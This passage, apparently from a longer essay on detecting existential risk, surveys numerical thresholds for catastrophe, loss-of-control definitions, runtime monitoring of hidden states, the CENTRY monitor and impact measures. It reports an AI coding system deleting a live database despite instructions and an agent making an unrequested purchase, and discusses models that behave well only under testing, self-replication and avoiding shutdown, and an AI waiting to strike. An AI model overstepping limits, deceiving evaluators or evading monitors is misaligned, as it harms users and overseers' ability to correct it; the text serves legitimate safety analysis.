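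World GDP was roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so the first condition describes a fall of about 99 percent. A world of one billion subsistence farmers, each producing $900 worth of goods a year, would have a GDP of $0.9 trillion. If this state lasted, it would count as a collapse, which fits Greaves's example of survivors who never regain advanced civilisation. If the same billion people each produced $5,000 worth a year, world GDP would be $5 trillion, and they would not meet the definition even if they never made any technological progress. Under Bostrom's fuller account, such permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe.

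The definition replaces "permanent" with a duration of a million years. This wording is exact, but people in 2100 would still have to predict whether a collapse would last that long.

Participants also understood the definition differently, even though its wording was exact. One sceptical participant doubled a forecast from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, partly because they realised that the definition covered more than sudden extinction. They had focused on the million years and given too little weight to a collapse this century that would make extinction nearly certain in the next.

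### Counting low well-being

For the follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the source of their disagreement. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent among the concerned participants and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

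The researchers also asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. Another part of the survey covered a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10, as people rate their own lives. These outcomes counted only if AI caused them, whether through misuse, accident or goals its makers did not intend.

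| What AI causes | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Over 60% die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the broader set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the broader set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Whether the broader definition narrowed the disagreement by 2100 depends on how one measures it. The ratio between the two groups fell from 167 to less than 5, but the difference in percentage points grew from about 20 to 27. Only when the period was extended to 1,000 years did the groups come closer on both measures. The concerned group placed most of the danger before 2100. The sceptics placed much of it later, with a 12 percent chance for the following century and 20 percent for the eight centuries after that. (These medians add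 up to more than the sceptics' 30 percent for the whole period, because medians of separate questions need not add up.)

The groups disagreed most about extinction. The concerned group gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally kill everyone by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02 percent. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4 percent against 2 percent, of a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI. The broader definition brings the groups' estimates closer together by adding outcomes like this one. But humanity might recover from a period of low well-being, or even from the loss of half its people. The groups' agreement about the whole set of outcomes is therefore mostly about severe harm, and they still disagree about existential catastrophe.

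The well-being threshold still has a practical advantage for an office, because interviewers could ask people every year to rate their lives. But their answers may not match how anyone else sees their situation. People born under a permanent dictatorship might rate their lives at 6 because they know nothing else or are afraid to give a lower number.

### A dollar scale for loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to put such situations on a single scale. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning detailed stories or arguments about how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss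 of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate what the outcome would cost.

Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two are about engineered pandemics and two about attacks on or failures of critical infrastructure. The others involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Stix and colleagues describe each scenario by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). They use cost in dollars as a proxy for both. They reason that disasters tend to cost more when they hurt more people or take longer to stop, as studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggest. They took about half of the cost estimates from published work on similar events and roughly calculated the rest.

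The costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, too wide a range for an ordinary graph, so the researchers use a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The number 5.5 × 10¹⁴ is $550 trillion, and its logarithm is 14.74. A cost of $550 trillion therefore scores 100. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is 9.15, and 9.15 ÷ 14.74 is 0.62, so a cost of $1.4 billion scores 62. Other costs work out as follows:

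| Cost | Score |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0 |
| $1 billion | 61 |
| $1.4 billion | 62 |
| $30 billion, the cheapest of the 12 scenarios | 71 |
| $1 trillion | 81 |
| $100 trillion, about one year of world GDP | 95 |
| $550 trillion | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in cost adds 6.8 points, so large differences near the top of the scale look small. The loss of a year's world output scores only five points below extinction.

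The researchers set the threshold at 62 based on a 2011 US government decision. The Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues call anything below the threshold a "deviation". They divide what lies above it into "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and affects all of humanity. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

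None of the 12 scenarios falls below the line, and Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover smaller events. The evidence for this is rather weak, since people who write scenarios about AI are usually worried about large disasters, and 28 of the 40 scenarios were excluded because nobody could estimate their cost in money. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future, because its outcome is too uncertain for their method, though it includes some of the cases that matter most for lock-in.

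A more basic problem is that the researchers use one dollar figure for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario. They acknowledge that the two can differ, but consider them roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. Every point on their graph therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. The method cannot correctly plot a harm that is mild but permanent, which would belong in a corner of the graph, away from the diagonal.

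The top of the scale, $550 trillion, is also hard to interpret as a price. It comes to about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people, while US agencies commonly value one life at more than $10 million when they compare the costs and benefits of a regulation. The sum does not include future generations.

Stix and colleagues say they found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature, and they describe their upper line of $550 trillion in losses as illustrative. The Forecasting Research Institute, however, had been using a numerical definition since 2023. If world GDP fell from $100 trillion to $1 trillion, losses would pass the $550 trillion line in the sixth year. A six-year collapse followed by full recovery would therefore score the same as extinction on the dollar scale, but it would not meet the institute's definition, which requires a collapse to last a million years.

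### Definitions in law

Lawmakers have mostly set much lower thresholds or none at all. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets no numerical threshold. It defines global catastrophic risk in terms of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, so permanent dictatorship does not count as existential. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on both kinds of risk every ten years, with expert estimates for the next thirty. This is probably the closest any government has come to the imagined office, though that office would report every three months.

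California's SB 53 does use numbers. Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
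- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The law also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough to require a report, far below the threshold of 50 people.

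New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold for "critical harm" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the Act that December brought its definitions into line with California's, which use a threshold of 50 people. The difference between 50 and 100 matters little, but a company that works in both states can now use one definition of catastrophe.

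The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which it defines as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require any deaths, and it includes cases where control could easily be regained. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Stix and colleagues compare with the code, has a much stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

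These definitions classify two recent incidents differently. An AI coding system deleted a company's entire live database after people had told it not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. A literal reading of the European code would count both incidents as loss of control, because people had failed to direct the systems reliably. The international report would not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases, since a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market. But that condition has no numerical threshold either, so an office would have to decide how large an impact is significant.

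A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control more broadly than the code does. Its definition includes cases where a system acts contrary to its instructions, works beyond its intended scope or pursues unintended goals. An office that counted every such case would probably record losses of control every day.

### Three test cases

Consider three things that might happen to a world with 8 billion people and a GDP of $100 trillion. In the first, a government takes over the world without killing anyone, keeps the economy growing and can never be removed. In the second, a plague kills 15 percent of humanity within two years, after which civilisation recovers. In the third, people have so few children that the population shrinks by 1 percent a year for centuries, while output per person stays the same.

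| Threshold | Permanent dictatorship | Plague | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% die within five years | No | Yes | No |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | No | After about 1,400 years |
| Unrecoverable collapse beginning before 2100 | No | No | No |
| Average well-being below 4 out of 10 | Only if people report it | Perhaps for a time | Perhaps never |
| $550 trillion in losses | No | Probably not | After about 35 years |
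| California's catastrophic risk | No | Only if a frontier model contributed | No |
| AI outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | Only if AI rules | Only if AI caused it and still acts freely | No |

The dictatorship is the only one of the three that is certainly an existential catastrophe under most value-based definitions, but none of the thresholds reliably detects it. Thresholds for deaths and GDP miss it because people survive and keep working. Definitions of loss of control miss it if the rulers are human and their AI systems obey them. The US Act's wording could cover it, because a permanent dictatorship might well "set back human civilization", but analysts could easily disagree about that.

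The plague gives the opposite result. It kills 1.2 billion people, which crosses the 10 percent threshold, although humanity recovers. Counting it is correct if the office wants to record global catastrophes, but not if it wants to record only existential ones. California's definition also depends on the cause. The plague is well above the law's threshold of 50 people if someone made the pathogen with expert-level help from a frontier model, but a natural plague with the same number of victims is outside the law.

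Slow decline shows why a threshold needs a baseline. The population falls by about 5 percent every five years and halves in 69 years, though no event kills anyone. Ordinary deaths could still confuse the count, because with a life expectancy of 80, about 9 percent of the people alive at the start of any five-year period would die by its end. The tournament's 10 percent threshold therefore makes sense only if forecasters count just the deaths that a disaster causes.

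The same decline scores far worse on the dollar scale. Compared with a world whose GDP stays at $100 trillion, the shrinking world's annual loss grows each year, and its cumulative loss passes $550 trillion after about 35 years. It would then score the same as extinction, even though 5.6 billion people would be alive and each producing as much as before. Measuring losses per person would avoid this but hide the decline completely. The scale was built for incidents with a beginning and an end, and it gives strange results for trends.

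### What an office could see in time

A measurable threshold may still be useless as a warning. If the plague kills at a steady rate over its two years, deaths pass 10 percent of the population after 16 months, when two thirds of the victims are already dead. Any sensible government would have acted on the first few thousand cases. The extinction threshold and the end of the million years in the definition of collapse would both come too late for anyone to act. The international report's definition of loss of control has a similar problem, because once there is no clear path to regaining control, there may be little left to do. Stix and colleagues add that people may lose control gradually and be unable to say when it happened.

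The low legal thresholds are more promising because ordinary reporting can show when an incident passes them, and humanity would still be able to respond. They are also likely to be passed fairly soon. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, a hundred times California's threshold for property damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to protect people before any catastrophe killed 10 percent of humanity. That depends on smaller disasters coming first, and an AI system might cause none while it waits until it is powerful enough to win.

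Counting deaths doesn't establish who or what caused them. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two "warning shots". In the first, AI would have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion in damage within three days. Within three years, a second event would have to kill 100,000 or cause $10 billion in damage. Anyone could check these figures, but the researchers also required more than 80 percent of a panel to agree that the first disaster would not have happened without recent advances in AI.

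The participants in that project spent much of their time looking for measurements that would be available by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, mainly because a negative answer would reassure the concerned group. If nothing measurable by 2030 is expected to bring informed people much closer to agreement, an office can't expect one early threshold to settle how great the danger is.

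The participants disagreed even about what some measurements would mean. The researchers asked them to consider world GDP growing by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, a figure that the World Bank could publish. Ten of the 22 participants thought that such growth would make an existential catastrophe from AI more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some would take it as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others would take it as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

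For the quiet dictatorship, it is better to watch how countries are governed. The institute's 2026 survey used the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert sees roughly a 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. An office tracking this number could see democracies fail one at a time, while others were still left to resist. But the index does not measure whether any of the new regimes could be removed, so the count would not change when removal became impossible.

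## Estimating danger from partial observations

A count of deaths or a democracy index records what has already happened. To report whether existential risk has risen, the imagined government office would have to infer the present danger from such records. Engineers face a smaller version of this problem when a computer uses imperfect sensors to estimate the chance that an aircraft or robot will crash. They have worked out what the best possible estimate is, but even that estimate can be badly wrong.

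### The monitoring problem

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, describe an autonomous plane that is coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The plane's camera system reports where the vehicle is, but it is sometimes wrong. After each report, a monitor estimates the risk of a collision, and the plane should abort the landing if the risk is too high. The problem has five parts:

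- a list of possible states, here the positions of the vehicle and the plane;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*), the chance that state *s* leads to state *s′* at the next step;
- observation probabilities *O*(*z* | *s*), the chance of seeing *z* when the state is *s*;
- a risk *r*(*s*) for each state, such as the chance of a crash within the next ten steps;
- a monitor, which is a rule that turns all the observations so far into one number.

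Since the monitor has no direct access to the state, it stores a *belief*, which is a probability for every state on the list. When a new observation *z* arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief in *s′* = *O*(*z* | *s′*) × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*) × (old belief in *s*) ÷ *N*

The sum runs over all the old states *s*, and dividing by *N* makes the new probabilities add up to one. The estimated risk is then the average of the risks, weighted by belief:

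estimated risk = Σ (belief in *s*) × *r*(*s*)

In one version of the airport example, the vehicle starts on the right and is equally likely to stay there or move to the middle. The camera reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. If the report is "middle", the middle position has a weight of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and the right has a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the vehicle is in the middle with probability 9/13, or 69 percent. If the risk of a collision were 20 percent from the middle and 2 percent from the right, the estimated risk would be about 14.5 percent.

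For the office, the states would be states of the world, the observations would be statistics and intelligence reports, and *r*(*s*) might be the chance of existential catastrophe within a century. This partly answers Osogami, because the method doesn't require anyone to observe the full state. But it does require a list of states, a risk for each one, and probabilities that connect the states to the observations.

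Some events have no obvious probability, such as a driver's decision to cross the runway. Junges and colleagues allow a model to leave the probabilities of these choices unspecified. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any choices consistent with the observations could produce. This is a sensible precaution for a plane. But if the office treated the decisions of nuclear-armed leaders this way, it would have to assume the worst about them every quarter, and its estimate would hardly ever change. To avoid this, it would need probabilities for what the leaders will do, and there is little evidence for estimating them.

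### The cost of an exact estimate

Open choices also make the calculation harder. Each possible choice leads to a different belief, and a monitor that updates step by step may have to store all of them. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2*n* + 1 states that require 2*ⁿ* beliefs, so a model with 101 states would require about a quadrillion.

An alternative to the step-by-step method makes a copy of the model for each observation in the sequence and solves for the worst case in a single calculation. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations. In one airport test with 20,232 states, the step-by-step method exceeded a limit of one second per answer in all 50 runs. The alternative method completed all 50, even with 500 observations in each.

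An exact estimate is feasible for a model with tens of thousands of states, but a model of the world would have far more. Thirty yes-or-no features produce about a billion states, and 300 produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The memory needed to store an exact belief and the time needed to update it both grow exponentially with the number of features (*Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, 2014). *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) adds that exact beliefs remain unmanageable even when the process itself has a compact description.

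The usual solution is to approximate. Boyen and Koller store a simplified belief and show that, under certain conditions, old errors shrink as the process continues, so the total error stays bounded however long the monitor runs. In their monitoring task, the approximation was orders of magnitude faster, with only a small loss of accuracy. However, errors shrink this way only if differences between past states gradually stop mattering. Under lock-in those differences keep mattering, so an early mistake about whether a regime is permanent might never fade.

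A cruder approximation is to round small probabilities down to zero. Junges and colleagues give an example in which a monitor drops a state with a probability of 1/4. Only the dropped state could have led to the next observation, so the monitor's model gives that observation a probability of zero. They show that the error from this kind of rounding has no upper limit. It would be a poor choice for an office concerned with existential risk, since many of the states that matter most to it have small probabilities.

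### States that look identical

Even with unlimited computing power, the office might be unable to tell a safe state from a dangerous one. Suppose the world is in one of two states that produce exactly the same observations. The risk of catastrophe is 1 percent in one and 50 percent in the other, and everything known so far gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The estimated risk is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

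The office would report 5.9 percent in both cases. That is about six times too high if the world is in the safer state and more than eight times too low if it is in the more dangerous one. To tell the two states apart, the office would need a new kind of observation. Better statisticians or a more powerful AI would not be enough, because any calculation gives the same result from the same data, or the same spread of results if the calculation is random.

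*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines the *ideal monitor* as the one whose estimates have the smallest average squared error. That monitor reports the expected risk given the observations, which is 5.9 percent in this example. The paper notes that an ideal monitor can still misjudge the risk. Here its typical error, the square root of the average squared error, is almost 15 percentage points. The office would tell the public more by publishing the two possible risks and their probabilities than by publishing the average, which is not the risk in either state.

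States that look identical today may look different later, and engineers who design fault-detection systems have an exact condition for when waiting helps. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) defines a system as not diagnosable if, however long one waits after a fault, some faulty run can leave the same observations as a run without a fault. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) distinguishes diagnosability, which means that observers can always detect a fault within a finite number of steps after it happens, from predictability, which means that they can always raise an alarm before it happens.

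Suppose an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory. Nothing seems out of the ordinary the day before, so nobody could have predicted the accident, but doctors notice unusual illness within weeks. The escape is diagnosable but not predictable, which may be good enough if governments can still contain the outbreak. Diagnosing human extinction afterwards is useless, so the office would have to predict it or diagnose an earlier event that people can still reverse. In Greaves's *Secret lock-in*, the public can neither predict nor diagnose what happens.

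The same problem arises when people test AI systems. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two hypotheses about a model's dispositions as behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if they give the same probability to every possible result. For example, a model might always follow its developer's rules, or it might follow them only in situations like the tests. Both hypotheses predict a perfect score, so a perfect score is no evidence for one over the other, however many times the same tests are repeated. The model's behaviour in situations the tests did not cover could still be very different depending on which hypothesis is true.

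### What an alarm means

More often, safe and dangerous states look different, but not reliably so. Suppose that danger is present on one occasion in 1,000. A detector raises an alarm on 90 percent of the dangerous occasions, and also on 1 percent of the safe ones. These rates look good, and one might expect an alarm to mean that danger is likely. Over 100,000 occasions, the results would on average be:

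| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No danger | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so an alarm means about an 8 percent chance of danger. False alarms far outnumber real ones because safe occasions are so much more common than dangerous ones. If the office used this detector once a quarter, it could expect a false alarm about every 25 years and a real one about every 280 years. Most of its staff would spend their careers without seeing a real alarm, and they might well learn to ignore the detector.

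The alarm is worth taking seriously because it raises the probability of danger from 0.1 percent to 8 percent. Whether 8 percent is enough to act on depends on what the danger is and what acting would require. Few people would board a plane with an 8 percent chance of crashing. If there is no alarm, the probability of danger falls to about 1 in 9,900.

Catching more cases of danger would do little to make the detector's alarms more reliable. Even if it caught every case, an alarm would mean only a 9 percent chance of danger. To raise that chance to 50 percent while catching 90 percent of cases, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 percent, eleven times lower than the original rate. If a second detector were added, both had the original error rates, and they made their errors independently, an alarm from both would mean an 89 percent chance of danger. But two detectors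 that respond to the same misleading signal will tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the second adds nothing.

All of this assumes that someone knows the figures of 90 percent, 1 percent and 1 in 1,000. Estimating a detector's error rates without past cases is a separate problem.

### Three kinds of ignorance

In the examples so far, the state is hidden but every probability is known. The office would also have to deal with unknown probabilities and pathways missing from its model.

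Skurka and colleagues replace each unknown probability with a range. Their monitor calculates the highest risk that any set of probabilities within the ranges would give. They call a monitor *cautious* if its estimate is never below the ideal monitor's, and they prove that theirs is cautious if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. A monitor that always reported a risk of 100 percent would also be cautious, so they look for a cautious monitor whose estimates are as close to the ideal monitor's as possible.

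In the example of the identical states, suppose the office knows only that the probability of the dangerous state is between 5 and 30 percent. The estimated risk is then between 3.45 and 15.7 percent. A cautious monitor reports 15.7 percent, while an ideal monitor, which uses the true probability of 10 percent, reports 5.9 percent. The cautious monitor has no more information about which state the world is in. Its caution only prevents an underestimate caused by using too low a probability.

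Skurka and colleagues use simulated runs of the system to estimate a range for each probability. The ranges start almost as wide as possible and narrow with more runs, but they stay wide for situations that the simulations rarely reach. The researchers compared a cautious monitor, which uses these ranges, with one that uses a single best guess for each probability. In a test where one robot tracks another, the best-guess monitor's estimate was below the ideal in almost half the cases, though usually by little, while the cautious monitor's estimate was almost never too low. In another test, designed to include very unlikely situations, the best-guess monitor sometimes gave a low risk when the true risk was high. These results are encouraging for anyone who worries about rare events, though the researchers could run as many simulations as they liked and see the hidden states in each one.

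A missing pathway is harder to deal with. Suppose there is another state, which nobody has thought of, that looks the same as the other two but carries a risk of 90 percent. If its probability is 20 percent and the other two share the rest in the same proportions as before, the best estimate would be

0.8 × 5.9% + 0.2 × 90% = 22.7%

The cautious monitor still reports 15.7 percent, so it is no longer cautious. Wider probability ranges might not fix this. Even if the office allowed the dangerous state to have any probability from 0 to 100 percent, the monitor could never report more than 50 percent, because that is the risk of the worst state on its list. More data would not reveal the mistake either, since everything the office sees fits the two states it knows about.

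The guarantees in the study depend on the model having the same states as the real system. Skurka and colleagues also ran "coarse" tests in which they withheld some of the system's variables from the monitor. One test used a 101-state version of the board game snakes and ladders, where the "risk" was the chance of soon reaching the final square. The cautious monitor worked as intended with all the variables, but a significant number of its estimates were too low when some were missing. This was not a significant problem in the other coarse tests they report, so missing variables do not always matter. But the method gives no warning when they do, and an office modelling the whole world would have to leave out far more variables than were withheld in the board game test.

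One response is to add a state called "something else" to the list, much as Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in his list of risks. This turns the missing pathway into an unknown probability. Suppose the office gives this state a risk of 100 percent and a probability of anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. The cautious estimate then rises to 0.8 × 15.7% + 20%, or about 33 percent. Most of that comes from the 20 percent figure, which is a guess. Because "something else" does not predict any particular observation, it is hard to see what evidence would narrow the range. The office's estimate would be higher, but it would not change as unknown dangers grew or disappeared.

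People sometimes discover that a pathway is missing from their list. If they see something that is very unlikely in every listed state, they have reason to suspect that the list is incomplete. But this works only if the missing pathway causes strange observations before it causes a catastrophe. Nuclear winter caused no such observations, and scientists discovered that pathway by studying smoke and climate.

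### What a new sensor is worth

Suppose the office could buy a sensor that perfectly distinguishes the two hidden states, which have risks of 1 and 50 percent. Its estimate would be 1 percent nine times out of ten and 50 percent otherwise, so the average would still be 5.9 percent. Because the sensor does not itself make the world safer, it is useful only if people act differently depending on what it shows.

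We assume that a precaution removes the whole risk, and we measure its cost as the highest chance of catastrophe that people would accept to avoid paying for it. The last column of the table shows the most the sensor could be worth, in the same units.

| Cost of the precaution | Best average loss without the sensor | Best average loss with it | Value of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (always take it) | 0.5 | 0 |
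| 3 | 3 (always take it) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5.9 (never take it) | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 5.9 (never take it) | 5.9 | 0 |

If the precaution costs 3, for instance, people without the sensor should always take it. With the sensor, they take it only in the dangerous state and accept the 1 percent risk in the safer one, so the average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The sensor has no value if the precaution costs only 0.5, which makes it worth taking in both states, or if it costs 60, which is too much in either. Cheap measures against an existential risk may therefore not need better monitoring. Information matters most for expensive measures, such as halting a whole line of research, which people would take only if the danger were high.

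A sensor also adds nothing if it gives the same readings in every state, or if people can already do as well without it. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti et al., 2026) illustrates this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. The robot starts on a random square and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it always knows where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. That would take eight sensors, one on each square other than the goal, but two sensors on the other squares of the right-hand column achieve the same average. The robot moves right until a sensor detects it and then moves down, which is a shortest route from every square. The other six sensors would provide more information about its position but would not get it to the corner any sooner.

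An office with a limited budget would face the same kind of choice, and there is no general method for making it. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, ask whether a fixed budget of observations can keep an agent's expected cost below some target. They prove that no algorithm can answer this in every case. The problem becomes solvable if the agent chooses each action using only its current observation. Zvizdenco and colleagues have since made such cases much faster to solve.

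These methods start from a complete model of the states and how they change. An office could use them to choose between sensors for dangers it already knows about, but they would assign no value to a sensor for a pathway missing from the model.

### CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor for AI systems that treats risk as hidden. It is meant to run for as long as a system is in use, with access to the system's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Three slowly changing hidden variables represent the risks from the system's data, hardware and model, and a fourth, faster one represents ordinary changes in its behaviour.

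In each cycle, the monitor predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of the hidden variables. It converts these estimates into three risk ratings between 0 and 1. If a rating is above its limit, the monitor intervenes, for example by cutting off a source of data, reducing the available computing power or switching to a safer model. Finally, it adjusts its own model and its rules for intervening.

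CENTRY measures how unexpected an interaction is by its *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability the monitor had assigned to it. Banerjee and Raju distinguish surprise from risk because how unusual an answer is does not determine whether it is harmful. The risk ratings have to come from the hidden variables, so their accuracy depends heavily on whether the monitor can infer those variables correctly.

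One of the most important of the paper's 28 theorems gives a minimum probability that all three risks will stay within their limits over a chosen period. It assumes that the monitor's estimates of the chance of exceeding each limit are accurate to within a known margin, and that the monitor can always find an intervention that keeps those estimates low enough. The proof adds up the small chances of failure. Most of the difficulty lies in getting accurate estimates, and the theorem does not show how to get them.

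Other results need similarly strong assumptions. One shows when the ratings approach the true risks, but it assumes that the monitor's beliefs about the hidden variables already approach the truth. Another shows when the monitor can trace a problem to the data, the hardware or the model. It requires each to affect the system's behaviour in a distinguishable way, which excludes states that look identical. Banerjee and Raju state these conditions openly and say that users would have to check them for each system.

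CENTRY has not yet been tested on a real AI system or a benchmark. The paper works through an example, with invented numbers, of an AI assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The assistant usually answers cautiously, so the monitor gives a confident answer without sources only a 4 percent chance. When a clinician asks about taking two medicines together, the assistant replies that no special review is needed. The surprise of this reply is −ln(0.04), or 3.2, above the chosen threshold of 2.5. The monitor rates the risk from data at 0.977, far above its limit of 0.3, and the other two risks below 0.04. It then disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

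The example explains clearly how the parts fit together, but it is not evidence that they work. Banerjee and Raju supply the monitor's beliefs about the hidden variables, so the monitor never has to infer from behaviour that the data are at fault. They also supply the effect of the intervention. The predicted data rating falls to 0.02, yet the predicted chance of another confident answer without sources is 3.9 percent, almost the same as the 4 percent before the incident.

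If 4 percent of the assistant's ordinary answers are surprising, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day would produce about 400 false alarms daily. Banerjee and Raju use surprise only to choose which interactions to examine more closely, and they use the risk ratings to decide when to intervene. But nobody yet knows how often those ratings would be wrong.

CENTRY is designed for hidden states and can learn probabilities as it runs, but missing pathways remain a problem, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. Its three sources of risk do not explicitly include human oversight, the setting in which people use the system, or interactions between several AI systems. Banerjee and Raju suggest adding variables, but people can only add variables for sources of risk they have already thought of.

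CENTRY can also learn to connect behaviour with its causes from a database of earlier incidents, audits and experiments in which investigators have gathered evidence about what went wrong. Hospitals could plausibly build such a database for a medical assistant, partly through deliberate tests, such as giving the assistant bad data and watching what changes. An office could record smaller AI failures in the same way, but it would have no record of an existential catastrophe. It would have to guess whether the behaviour that comes before one resembles the behaviour that comes before a wrong answer about medicines.

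## Limits on an AI agent's impact and on its actions

A monitor such as CENTRY is only as useful as its estimate of the danger. Designers can also restrain an AI agent without estimating the danger or specifying the catastrophe. They can penalise the agent for any change it makes to the world, or let it take only a fixed number of actions before a human has to approve more. If such a limit did prevent catastrophes, the imagined government office could check that agents obeyed it without having a list of pathways.

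### Penalising change

Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but could not list everything a robot should leave alone. The paper therefore suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. Either approach requires an *impact measure*, a number for how much an agent changes the world compared with some baseline.

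Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a measure that would hold back even a very powerful AI. They would have the AI maximise

U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets the weight given to impact. The value of u has an upper limit so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by doing its task ever more thoroughly.

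Their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing, so both cases are possible. X means that the signal arrives, and ¬X that it does not. To compare the two cases, designers would choose millions or even billions of features that are as varied as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these features, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any V:

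R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Suppose the only feature is whether share prices in Shanghai rise tomorrow, and the chance of a rise is 50 percent without the AI. If the AI filters someone's spam and this raises the chance to 50.1 percent, R is 0.001. If the AI seizes the exchange and makes a rise certain, R is 0.5.

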